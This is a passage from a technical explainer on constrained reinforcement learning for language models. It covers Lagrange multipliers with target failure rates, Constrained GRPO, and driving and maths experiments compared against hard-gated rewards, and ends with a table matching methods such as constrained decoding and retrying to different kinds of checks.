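Suppose the target failure rate for invoices is 1%, the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 5 and 9% of a batch fails. The multiplier rises to $0.5 + 5 \times 0.08 = 0.9$. Record C, which has 11 correct fields but fails the consistency check, was worth $0.92 - 0.50 = 0.42$ before the update, more than the 0.17 for the record of zeros. It is now worth only 0.02. If the failure rate drops to 0.5% in the next batch, the multiplier falls only to 0.875. With a 1% target, the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 per batch but rise by almost 5, so the penalty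 may stay high long after failures have become rare.

At any moment the multiplier $\lambda$ is a finite penalty, so Besanson's argument still applies. However, the designer chooses a target failure rate, which is easier to interpret than a penalty. A target of zero would undo this advantage, because $\lambda$ could then never fall and every new failure would raise it.

The target applies to an average over prompts, so a model that always fails on the longest 1% of invoices and never on the rest still meets a 1% target. Training may also fail to converge. Li, Ju and Shroff show this with a simple problem in which the model and the multiplier alternately overshoot. At each step, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+k^2}$, where $k$ depends on the step size. With $k=0.1$, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. The average over all steps may still be good,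 but developers deploy the final model. Li, Ju and Shroff propose updates that use a prediction of the next gradient, and prove that the final model then converges under idealised conditions.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine multipliers with GRPO. They keep the weights on the reward and the costs positive and make them sum to one, so a constraint that the model keeps violating can take over almost the whole update. Like GDPO, their method normalises the reward and each cost separately within the group before adding them up:

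$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i} - \bar{C}_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}$$

Adding the terms before normalising them would bring back GRPO's hidden weights, and raising one multiplier would also change the influence of the other constraints. Normalising them separately avoids this, but the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

The driving experiment includes a comparison between Constrained GRPO and a hard gate. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model plans a car's path. The benchmark's score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or breaks certain other rules. Otherwise it depends on progress, comfort and similar qualities. One version of GRPO used this score as the reward, while Constrained GRPO was trained with the target of satisfying each of three rules in 99% of cases.

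| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO with the hard-gated score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constrained GRPO, signals added before normalising | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 |

(PPO is an older policy-gradient method that trains a second network to estimate future reward.)

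Training with the hard gate lowered the model's average on the same score used as its reward. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a single violation removing the whole learning signal. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the average was 0.651 before training. Most real scenes therefore already earned a positive score, and many groups should have contained successes. Constrained GRPO did much better but also missed its targets on the test scenes. In the real test scenes, the car stayed in the drivable area 92.8% of the time and avoided causing collisions 95.7% of the time.

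The second experiment is closer to structured output. It trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with brevity as the reward and three constraints: a correct answer, the right format and a whole-number answer. The baseline was GDPO with fixed weights.

| Model size | Correct, GDPO (%) | Correct, constrained (%) | Right format, GDPO (%) | Right format, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
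| 1.5B | 62.9 | 71.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 3B | 77.0 | 80.2 | 91.1 | 98.7 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 88.7 | 99.0 | 98.9 |

The constraints mainly improved correctness. At 7B, GDPO shortened responses to an average of 127 tokens and lost accuracy, while the constrained model averaged 257 tokens. The multipliers kept the model from sacrificing correct answers for brevity. Giving the brevity bonus only to correct answers might have done the same, but the experiment did not include such a hard gate, so the comparison between gates and multipliers remains open for text.

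### Matching the method to the check

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Checks it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate in the reward | Nothing about a single output | Little to learn from when few outputs pass | Any check a program can run during training |
| Checking and retrying | No output that fails the check gets through | Repeated generation, and some inputs with no result | Any check that can run before the output takes effect |
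| Constrained decoding | Syntax and much of the schema, if the output finishes | Lower accuracy, or the expense of a draft | Rules a parser can apply token by token |
| Multiplier with a target rate | At best, an average failure rate near the target | Tuning, and training that may not settle | Any pass-or-fail check with a tolerable failure rate |

A developer can combine these methods. For invoices, constrained decoding after a short draft could enforce syntax and field types, and a program could check the arithmetic before booking the record and send mismatches to an accountant. Training would then not need a hard arithmetic check to protect the accounting system, and the model could be rewarded for copying the invoice faithfully, including a supplier's mistake.
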